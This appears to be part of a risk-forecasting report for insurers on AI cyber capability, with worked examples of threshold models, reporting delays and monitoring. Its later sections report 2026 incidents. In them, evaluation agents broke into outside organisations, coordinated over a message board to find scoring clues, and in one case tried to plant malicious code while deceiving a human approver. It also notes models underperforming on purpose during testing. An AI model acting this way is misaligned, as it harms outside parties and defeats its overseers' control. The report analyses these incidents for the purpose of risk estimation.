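METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model should complete half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to cyber tasks, usually with a success rate of 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how much the best models' horizons would grow in a year at each measured doubling time.

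| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI, cyber, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

AISI's later estimate implies that a year-old cyber risk assessment describes attackers whose best models had time horizons about a sixth as long as today's. The gap may be even larger, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both of AISI's trends. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in December AISI still saw no evidence of a slowdown.

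METR's three figures differ widely even though they come from overlapping data. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's previous set gave a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days instead of 89, which means growth of tenfold rather than 17-fold in a year. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error that large shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

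Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 came from models passing through that easier range, so extending the trend may give dates that are too early.

Growth in capability is also different from growth in risk. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and its results don't show how well models would do against defended systems. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks exaggerate progress even for ordinary work. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real research tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend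 implied.

Risk can also grow faster than capability. If AI raises the success rate of an attack's hardest step from 1% to 20% and the other steps stay the same, the attack succeeds 20 times as often.

### Forecasting the risk and the date separately

The main remedy is to estimate the risk at each level of a risk indicator and separately forecast when models will reach each level. SaferAI's experts made the first kind of estimate for two cyber benchmarks. An analyst can then change the forecast dates when new evidence about AI progress comes in, without asking the cyber experts again.

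Suppose the event rate is λ₀ a year until models cross some threshold and λ₁ afterwards. If they cross it after c years, the chance of at least one event in T years is

1 − exp(−(λ₀c + λ₁(T − c)))

This is the earlier formula for a steady rate, except that the expected number of events is now a sum over two periods. If the rate changes continuously, the analyst replaces the sum with the area under the curve of the rate over time. Nobody knows c, so the analyst finally calculates the chance for each possible date and averages the results, giving more weight to the likelier dates.

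For example, suppose that the rate is 0.2% a year before the threshold and 2% a year after it, and that models are equally likely to cross it at the start of each of the next four years. The five-year chance is 9.5% if they cross it at the start of the first year, 7.9% for the second, 6.2% for the third and 4.5% for the fourth. The average is 7.0%. An analyst who used the old rate for all five years would have estimated 1.0%, and one who used the new rate throughout would have estimated 9.5%.

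The same forecast gives a separate risk for each year. The new rate has a 25% chance of applying in the first year, so that year's risk is 0.65%, more than three times the old rate. The risk rises to 1.1% in the second year, 1.55% in the third and 2% after that. An insurer that sells one-year policies would therefore base its price on the 0.65% risk now and expect to raise it at each renewal.

Experts disagree about timing, partly because the speed of progress is changing. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*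 (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed much of the most useful evidence from the published version.

Suppose the threshold was two years away at the earlier pace. The table shows the risk implied by METR's range, using the same invented rates and assuming the new pace continues.

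| Pace of progress | Threshold crossed after | Chance in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the earlier pace | 8 months | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| 2 times | 12 months | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| 1.3 times | 18 months | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Same as before | 24 months | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Much slower | more than 5 years | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The five-year risk changes little across the range of paces METR gives. Over one year, the fastest pace quadruples the risk, because it is the only pace at which the threshold falls within the year. Forecasters who expect a much slower pace, like most of the Forecasting Research Institute's first panel, get a very different five-year figure.

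The rate after the threshold usually matters more than the date. If experts' estimates of that rate range from 0.5% to 8% a year, the five-year chance in the original example ranges from 2% to 24%, with the dates unchanged. This 16-fold disagreement about the rate is small compared with the 200-fold disagreement among the epidemic forecasters.

### Where the two estimates go wrong

Even forecasters who know a test well can be wrong about when models will pass it. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. An analyst who took AISI's prediction as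 certain would have estimated the year's risk in the example at 0.2%. Allowing a 20% chance that AISI was wrong would have raised the estimate to 0.56%.

METR's own staff have made similar mistakes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR researcher's forecasts for software engineering, which looked much too conservative about a month later.

Forecasters can also err in the opposite direction when they infer harm from test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's first panel expected AI to match top virologists years later than it did, but the second panel greatly overestimated how much language models would help novices in the laboratory. An analyst who combined the two kinds of forecast would have predicted the capability too late and overestimated its uplift. These errors may partly cancel out, but analysts should not rely on that.

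Tests also become less informative when models pass nearly every task, because the results can show that models have crossed a threshold but not how far beyond it they are. AISI had to limit models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per task, because they otherwise succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

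Murray and colleagues raise the related problem that testers may not get the best performance out of a model, either through lack of effort or because the model deliberately does badly. That would make the estimates too low in every scenario, since all the estimates depend on the same scores.

Attackers may also take a while to use a new capability. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled and no security team responding. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Criminals would have to get past the safeguards, find a way in and avoid detection. If these obstacles delay the higher rate by a year, the five-year chance in the example falls from 7.0% to 5.3%.

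For cyber attacks, it may be useful to forecast when somebody will release an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight model it had tested was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released in early to mid 2025. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models could match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027. If the 2% rate starts only when such a model appears, the risk for a one-year policy beginning today would be 1.4% with a release in four months and 0.5% with a release in ten.

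Defenders also have time to react. If companies patch faster and halve the new rate two years after the threshold, the five-year chance falls to 5.6%. The two-part estimate can include delays and defences, but analysts must make another judgement for each, and there is little evidence on how quickly either happens.

### Incidents that nobody has reported yet

Recent months tend to look safer than they were because some of their incidents haven't been reported yet. An analyst who knows how long reports usually take can correct for this by dividing the number of reports so far by the share that normally arrives by this point. The table shows invented figures as of the end of December.

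| Quarter | Reports so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 76 | 95% | 80 |
| April to June | 68 | 80% | 85 |
| July to September | 60 | 60% | 100 |
| October to December | 36 | 30% | 120 |

Reports fall by more than half over the year, while estimated incidents rise by half. The final quarter's estimate is the least certain because it multiplies a small count by more than three, and chance alone gives it a range of roughly 80 to 160. If no reports had arrived for that quarter, the corrected estimate would be zero whatever share the analyst used, so the analyst would need a prior, as with any record of zero events.

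The correction also assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose a new law makes companies report faster, so that 45% of incidents are reported within the quarter instead of 30%. The 36 reports would then mean 80 incidents, and the apparent rise over the year would disappear. If lawyers instead advised companies to wait, and only 20% were reported within the quarter, the 36 reports would mean 180 incidents. New York's reporting duties could change delays when they begin in 2027.

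An analyst can check for changes in reporting speed by looking at older quarters. In the example, half of the reports that arrive within six months normally arrive in the first three. If 60% of the July to September reports had arrived that early, reporting was probably speeding up. But this check takes an extra quarter, and by then the insurer may have sold policies based on the wrong trend. The analyst also has to estimate normal delays from incidents old enough for late reports to have arrived, because the known incidents from the latest quarter include only those reported quickly. The correction accounts only for incidents that somebody will eventually report.

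Measurements of AI capability are also reported late. METR says testing a model's time horizon takes at least one or two weeks and that publishing the result can take much longer. Its public tracker also leaves out models that companies use internally before release. Anthropic had estimated that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 after METR included unreleased models.

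### Giving old data less weight

An analyst can give older data less weight instead of forecasting thresholds. One way is to choose a half-life, the time it takes for data to lose half its weight. Suppose a group of deployments had 2, 4 and 12 incidents in three successive years, with 1,000 deployment-years in each. Weighting all years equally gives a rate of 0.6% per deployment-year. With a half-life of one year, the weights are ¼, ½ and 1, and the rate is 0.83%. With a half-life of six months, the rate is 1.0%.

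All of these are below the latest year's rate of 1.2%, and next year's may be higher still. A shorter half-life reduces the lag, but a weighted average of past rates cannot exceed the highest of them, so it will underestimate any new peak.

Discounting has a larger effect on a clean record. If a setting has had no incidents in ten years, with 100 deployment-years in each, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 0.3%. With a half-life of six months, those ten years count as only about 72 deployment-years, and the limit rises to 4.2%. The higher limit seems too pessimistic if nothing has changed, but it may be too optimistic if the company installed a new model yesterday. A half-life discounts data by age, but data usually goes out of date because the setting has changed.

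The analyst could therefore discount older data when something changes. Suppose agents had five incidents in 500 deployment-years before a new model arrived, and one in the first 20 deployment-years afterwards. Pooling all the data gives a rate of 1.2%, and using only the new data gives 5%. If the analyst gives the old record a tenth of its original weight, so that it counts as 0.5 incidents in 50 deployment-years, the combined estimate is 2.1%. The choice of a tenth is a judgement, though comparing incident rates before and after earlier model changes could inform it.

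### When to estimate again

A sensible rule for when to re-estimate a risk would cover model updates and larger computing budgets as well as announced releases. A model can change without getting a new name. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A larger computing budget can also matter, since AISI found that recent models gained the most from higher token limits.

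Repeating the whole analysis after each model release would be impractical. METR added five models to its tracker in February 2026 alone, while a single SaferAI scenario can take experts a month. Murray and colleagues also point out that evidence from experiments with human users and from red-teaming (having experts try to make a model misbehave) is about particular models and soon becomes obsolete. After a release, an analyst could instead rerun the benchmarks and go back to the experts only if the new score is outside the range they considered.

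A new permission can increase the possible loss before any new data exists. If a company raises the largest refund its agent may issue from $500 to $50,000, the most it can lose from one bad refund rises 100-fold that day. The analyst can recalculate the maximum loss immediately and estimate the incident rate later.

After a near miss, the analyst should update the estimate for the safeguard that failed. Suppose a review step misses either 1% or 10% of destructive actions, and the analyst initially considers both equally likely, so the estimated miss rate starts at 5.5%. If the step misses the first action it checks, the estimate rises to 9.2%. If it catches 19 actions before missing one, the estimate rises only to 6.6%. An analyst who updates only after failures will overestimate the risk, so the records need to include successes too.

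Some changes happen outside the company, so estimates also need an expiry date in case no internal event prompts analysts to revise them. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons grow by about 56% between quarterly reviews and almost sixfold between annual ones, so quarterly reviews seem reasonable for cyber misuse. The centre also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. An expired estimate needs checking, but it may not change much.

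### Monitoring in place of loss history

Some in the insurance business hope that continuous monitoring can make up for the lack of data on past AI losses. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq suggests it may become an "actuarial substitute for missing AI loss history". Insurers would receive data on a system's errors, changes in its behaviour, how often people override it, and which version was running at the time. The commentary predicts that insurers will offer worse terms, or no cover, to companies without such monitoring.

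This data would fix several of the problems above. The insurer would learn about a new model or permission immediately instead of at the yearly renewal, and it would have an up-to-date count of agent tasks to use as a denominator. It would also receive reports of near misses with little delay. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so some of the records will exist anyway.

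But monitoring data doesn't show how much money an error costs, or even whether a change in the data is good or bad. In setting B, the safeguards stop 480 of the coding agents' destructive actions a year. Suppose that number rises to 600. If the safeguards still stop 96%, the agents now begin 625 destructive actions and 25 get through. If the safeguards have improved and stop 99%, only six get through. The insurer can't tell which has happened unless it also tests the safeguards or counts the failures.

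Car insurers face a similar question when they install devices that record hard braking, but they have enough crash data to check whether drivers who brake hard crash more often. AI insurers lack the loss data to make the same check. The Mondaq commentary presents no loss data to support its claim. The people it quotes include Nik Kairinos, the chief executive of Raids AI, who says insurers are being asked to cover systems they can't inspect or predict. He may be right, but his company sells monitoring, so an insurer should ask for evidence that customers with better monitoring scores have lower losses.

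Monitoring is also weak against attacks from outside, because an insurer can learn little from a company's logs of its own AI about criminals who are using a different model to look for flaws in the company's network. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) argues that insurability depends on time as much as probability, because companies and insurers need a gap between the appearance of a risk and the losses it causes. If attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of finding it, a warning in the next day's data comes too late.

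Where mistakes are frequent and mostly small, as in setting B, monitoring could make up for much of the missing history within a year or two, because the insurer would see hundreds of attempted actions and dozens of losses. In setting C, the plant control system, monitoring would probably record faults but no accidents, so the insurer would still need a model of the plant, and a policy limit in case that model is wrong.

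## Testing the methods against incidents of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of at least five outside organisations. No customer was using these agents and no criminal was directing them, so the incidents are a hard test for methods that start from customers or attackers. An espionage campaign in 2025 is also relevant to SaferAI's estimate that AI lowered the expected loss from state espionage.

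### Break-ins during tests

The largest incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test would score them.

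OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to 10–13 July. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's customers lost no data, but the company quarantined the internal model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six of 141,006 runs had got into real systems at three organisations. The earliest dated from April. All six involved an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluator, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the environment had a live internet connection. In the worst case, Claude reached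 a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Anthropic (2026) later described a fourth incident, from January, whose transcripts the first search had missed.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident on 25–28 July, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) also mentions a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model.

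In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI tests, the models ran without some of the safeguards that their developers put on released products, and nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to stop them in time. Many of the agents were also stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The danger may therefore be concentrated in tests where a persistent agent has a task it can't do, can reach real systems, and isn't monitored live.

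These incidents don't show that tests cause the largest expected losses. None of the accounts gives a loss in dollars, whereas a single deepfake call cost Arup about $25.6 million. Incidents in tests are also unusually likely to be discovered, because developers can search full transcripts of their tests, which nobody can do for criminals running open-weight models on their own machines. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no more cases, which suggests that such break-ins are rare, at least in the activity that Anthropic records.

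### What the methods left out

SaferAI's nine scenarios all begin with a human attacker, so none covers an AI agent that attacks an outside party during a test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has a co-author at Irregular, so the gap probably reflects the paper's scope rather than unfamiliarity with cyber tests. But a developer that treated the nine scenarios as a full list of AI-related cyber risks would have overlooked the risks in its own test environments.

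A map of which firms use which models would have missed the victims too. Hugging Face was exposed because the agents expected to find information about their test there, and it would have been exposed even if it had never used an OpenAI model. One organisation in Anthropic's disclosure merely shared a name with a fictional company in a test. Analysts would have needed a map of developers instead, showing how many agents each one runs, what those agents can reach, and who monitors them. It should also include outside evaluators, since the first three Anthropic incidents all involved Irregular's environment.

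Zhu's ranking of AI systems by their authority would have worked for AISI, whose agents had open internet access and could act without approval. It would have failed for OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents were supposed to have no internet access. Ranking such agents correctly requires testing what they can actually reach.

Near misses gave the clearest warning. OpenAI found that an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May and that another gained unintended internet access on 26 May. A team at the company noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal software service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations, but the managers who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board. A log of precursors, like the one American nuclear regulators keep, could have brought these events together before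 the attack, though somebody would still have had to judge how close each came to a break-in at another company.

AISI had considered the risk of giving test agents internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Setting a date to reassess the risk might have helped more than a better method of estimating it.

Some analysts had warned about developers' internal use of AI well before 2026. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that checks just before release come too late to deal with risks from testing and internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined models that companies use internally and counted loss of control among the main threats. Both papers identified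 the right setting, but their warnings were general and did not estimate a rate.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a more specific assessment, a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV reports that Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" and raised concerns about AI developers using such models heavily to write critical code. METR (2026) reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect bad behaviour. An early version of the same model had already broken into an outside system in January, though nobody knew this until August. The break-in gives some support to METR's doubts, because serious misbehaviour had escaped Anthropic's attention. It doesn't refute the risk rating, because it wasn't the kind of sabotage the report considered.

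### Ten runs out of 122

Agents went beyond their instructions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. The interval covers only chance variation between runs like these. AISI chose both the runs and the conditions, so 8.2% is not a general rate for AI agents.

The result depends heavily on which models AISI tested.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
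|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

At these rates, about 26 of the 122 runs would have included unsanctioned actions if all had used Mythos 5, and three or four if all had used GPT-5.6 Sol.

The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, which they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused, so one run could make misbehavior more likely in later runs. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 41 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

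Safeguards make an even larger difference. OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during cyber tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The same reduction would cut AISI's 8.2% to less than 0.1%, but it might not apply to AISI's agents because OpenAI used a different test. Even at 0.08%, a product that ran a million such tasks a year would have about 800 incidents, though few customers ask an agent to break into systems.

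AISI and Anthropic published further findings on 23 October. Anthropic replayed the attack on the open-source project from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so it is consistent with the 21% in the table. The replays make it less likely that Mythos 5's poor result in July was bad luck.

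Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, some 1,900 times lower than AISI's. Anthropic was looking for break-ins, whereas AISI was looking for any unsanctioned action against outsiders. Their tasks and mix of models also differed, and Anthropic's search is known to have missed at least one incident.

OpenAI's incident shows how much the measured rate of participation can depend on the denominator within a single evaluation. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of those on the message board, but at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. Wijk and colleagues also found that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and that over 90% of these joined. The highest figure is useful for deciding how urgently to shut down such a board, while an insurer would count all 700 agents as one event.

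### One espionage campaign and an average loss

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in about 30 attacks on companies and governments that September. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again* reports that AI automated as much as 80% to 90% of the work. SaferAI's paper appeared a month later and gave a below-baseline estimate for state espionage.

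The campaign doesn't refute that estimate. Suppose such units would cause average losses of $100 million a year without AI and $80 million with it. They would be spying in either case, and some would probably use AI, so the occasional AI-assisted campaign is compatible with a lower average. SaferAI also modelled espionage against an arms maker, while this campaign had a much wider range of targets. And some of the 30 attacks might have happened without Claude.

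But the campaign does bear on the reasoning behind the estimate. The reasoning SaferAI got from its simulated experts was that AI would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but this state-backed group handed most of its work to AI. Suppose an analyst was 60% sure that AI slows such attackers, and thinks a campaign like this had a 10% chance of coming to light in 2025 if that is true and a 40% chance if AI helps them. The analyst's confidence should then fall from 60% to 27%.

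How far the analyst's confidence falls depends on those two chances. A state might use AI because it is cheap, even if it makes each attack less effective. If allowing for this raises the 10% to 30%, confidence falls only to 53%. Comparing the success rates and costs of many campaigns, with and without AI, would give stronger evidence than another single case, but neither the attackers nor most victims publish those figures.

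### How late the reports came

At the end of June 2026, at least two of the break-ins during tests had already happened, but an analyst surveying public reports would have found none of them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation noticed | When it told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | about 8 months |
| Three organisations breached by Claude models | from April | 24 July | 30 July | up to 4 months |
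| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19 July | 21 July | 11 days |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 10 days |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the date of AISI's disclosure. Hugging Face had itself reported the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before the company noticed the incidents. It then disclosed the first three within a week and the January one within about six weeks. Rules requiring faster reporting would therefore have helped less than searching the transcripts earlier.

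The disclosures came close together partly because OpenAI's announcement prompted others to look. A chart by disclosure date would show a sudden wave of incidents between July and September, even though they occurred over at least seven months. A burst of searching like this would also distort the usual correction for late reports. Databases can add further delay. OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for example, is dated 1 September but covers break-ins between April and July.

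Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. The agents made roughly 18,000 posts on the wiki, according to Muncaster. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases a company has found and not disclosed.

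Searches that find nothing are also useful, though they rarely make the news. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. An analyst estimating the rate of break-ins across all evaluators needs to include METR's runs in the denominator.

### What a fair advance test would require

The danger of developers' tests was less obvious before these incidents than it seems now, and even a competent map might not have rated them as high-risk. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had come as a surprise. AISI, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, didn't anticipate the extent or severity of what its agents did.

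Hindsight can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used lessons from that incident to make its monitor better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

To test a risk map fairly, analysts should publish it before the period it covers, with a probability or rate for each setting. They should also set the denominator for the rates and define a serious incident in advance. The list of settings should include an "other" category, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed. If many incidents fall into that category, the map is missing important settings, even if its estimates for the listed ones are accurate.

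If forecasters publish probabilities, we can penalise those who warn about everything. One common rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a serious incident to each of 50 settings, and another gives each 1%. The second forecaster scores better unless at least two settings have incidents. Under this rule, we could credit the early warnings about internal use only after also counting the warnings that no incident followed.

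The analyst should also count independent events. Suppose a map marks four of 20 settings as high-risk, and three of the next year's five incidents occur in those four. If incidents were equally likely in every setting, a map that marked four at random would do at least this well 6% of the time. But if one misconfiguration caused all three of those incidents, they count as one event, which leaves three events in total and one in a marked setting. A random map would do at least that well 49% of the time.

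A map might score well only because it marks the settings people use most. The analyst should therefore compare its score with those of simple rules, such as ranking settings by amount of use or by last year's incidents. If the map does no better than these rules, the work that went into it has added little to the ranking.

The outcome data is probably the hardest part. If Anthropic searches every cyber test but few firms examine what their coding agents do, tests will seem to account for a larger share of incidents than they do. Someone, preferably not whoever made the map, would have to search a random sample from every setting with equal care. According to The Decoder, METR says that investigating incidents at developers would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models, and permission to search training data for similar incidents. Random sampling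 would also require companies to give outsiders access even when they believe nothing has gone wrong.

Even ideal data couldn't validate the estimates for the rarest events soon enough to be useful. An analyst would need roughly 400 plant-years of records to distinguish a 2% yearly chance of an accident at a plant like the one in setting C from a 4% chance, and the control systems would change many times before one plant could supply those records. The analyst could instead test parts of the estimate, for example by predicting how many of 1,000 staged faults the plant's safeguards will stop and then staging the faults.
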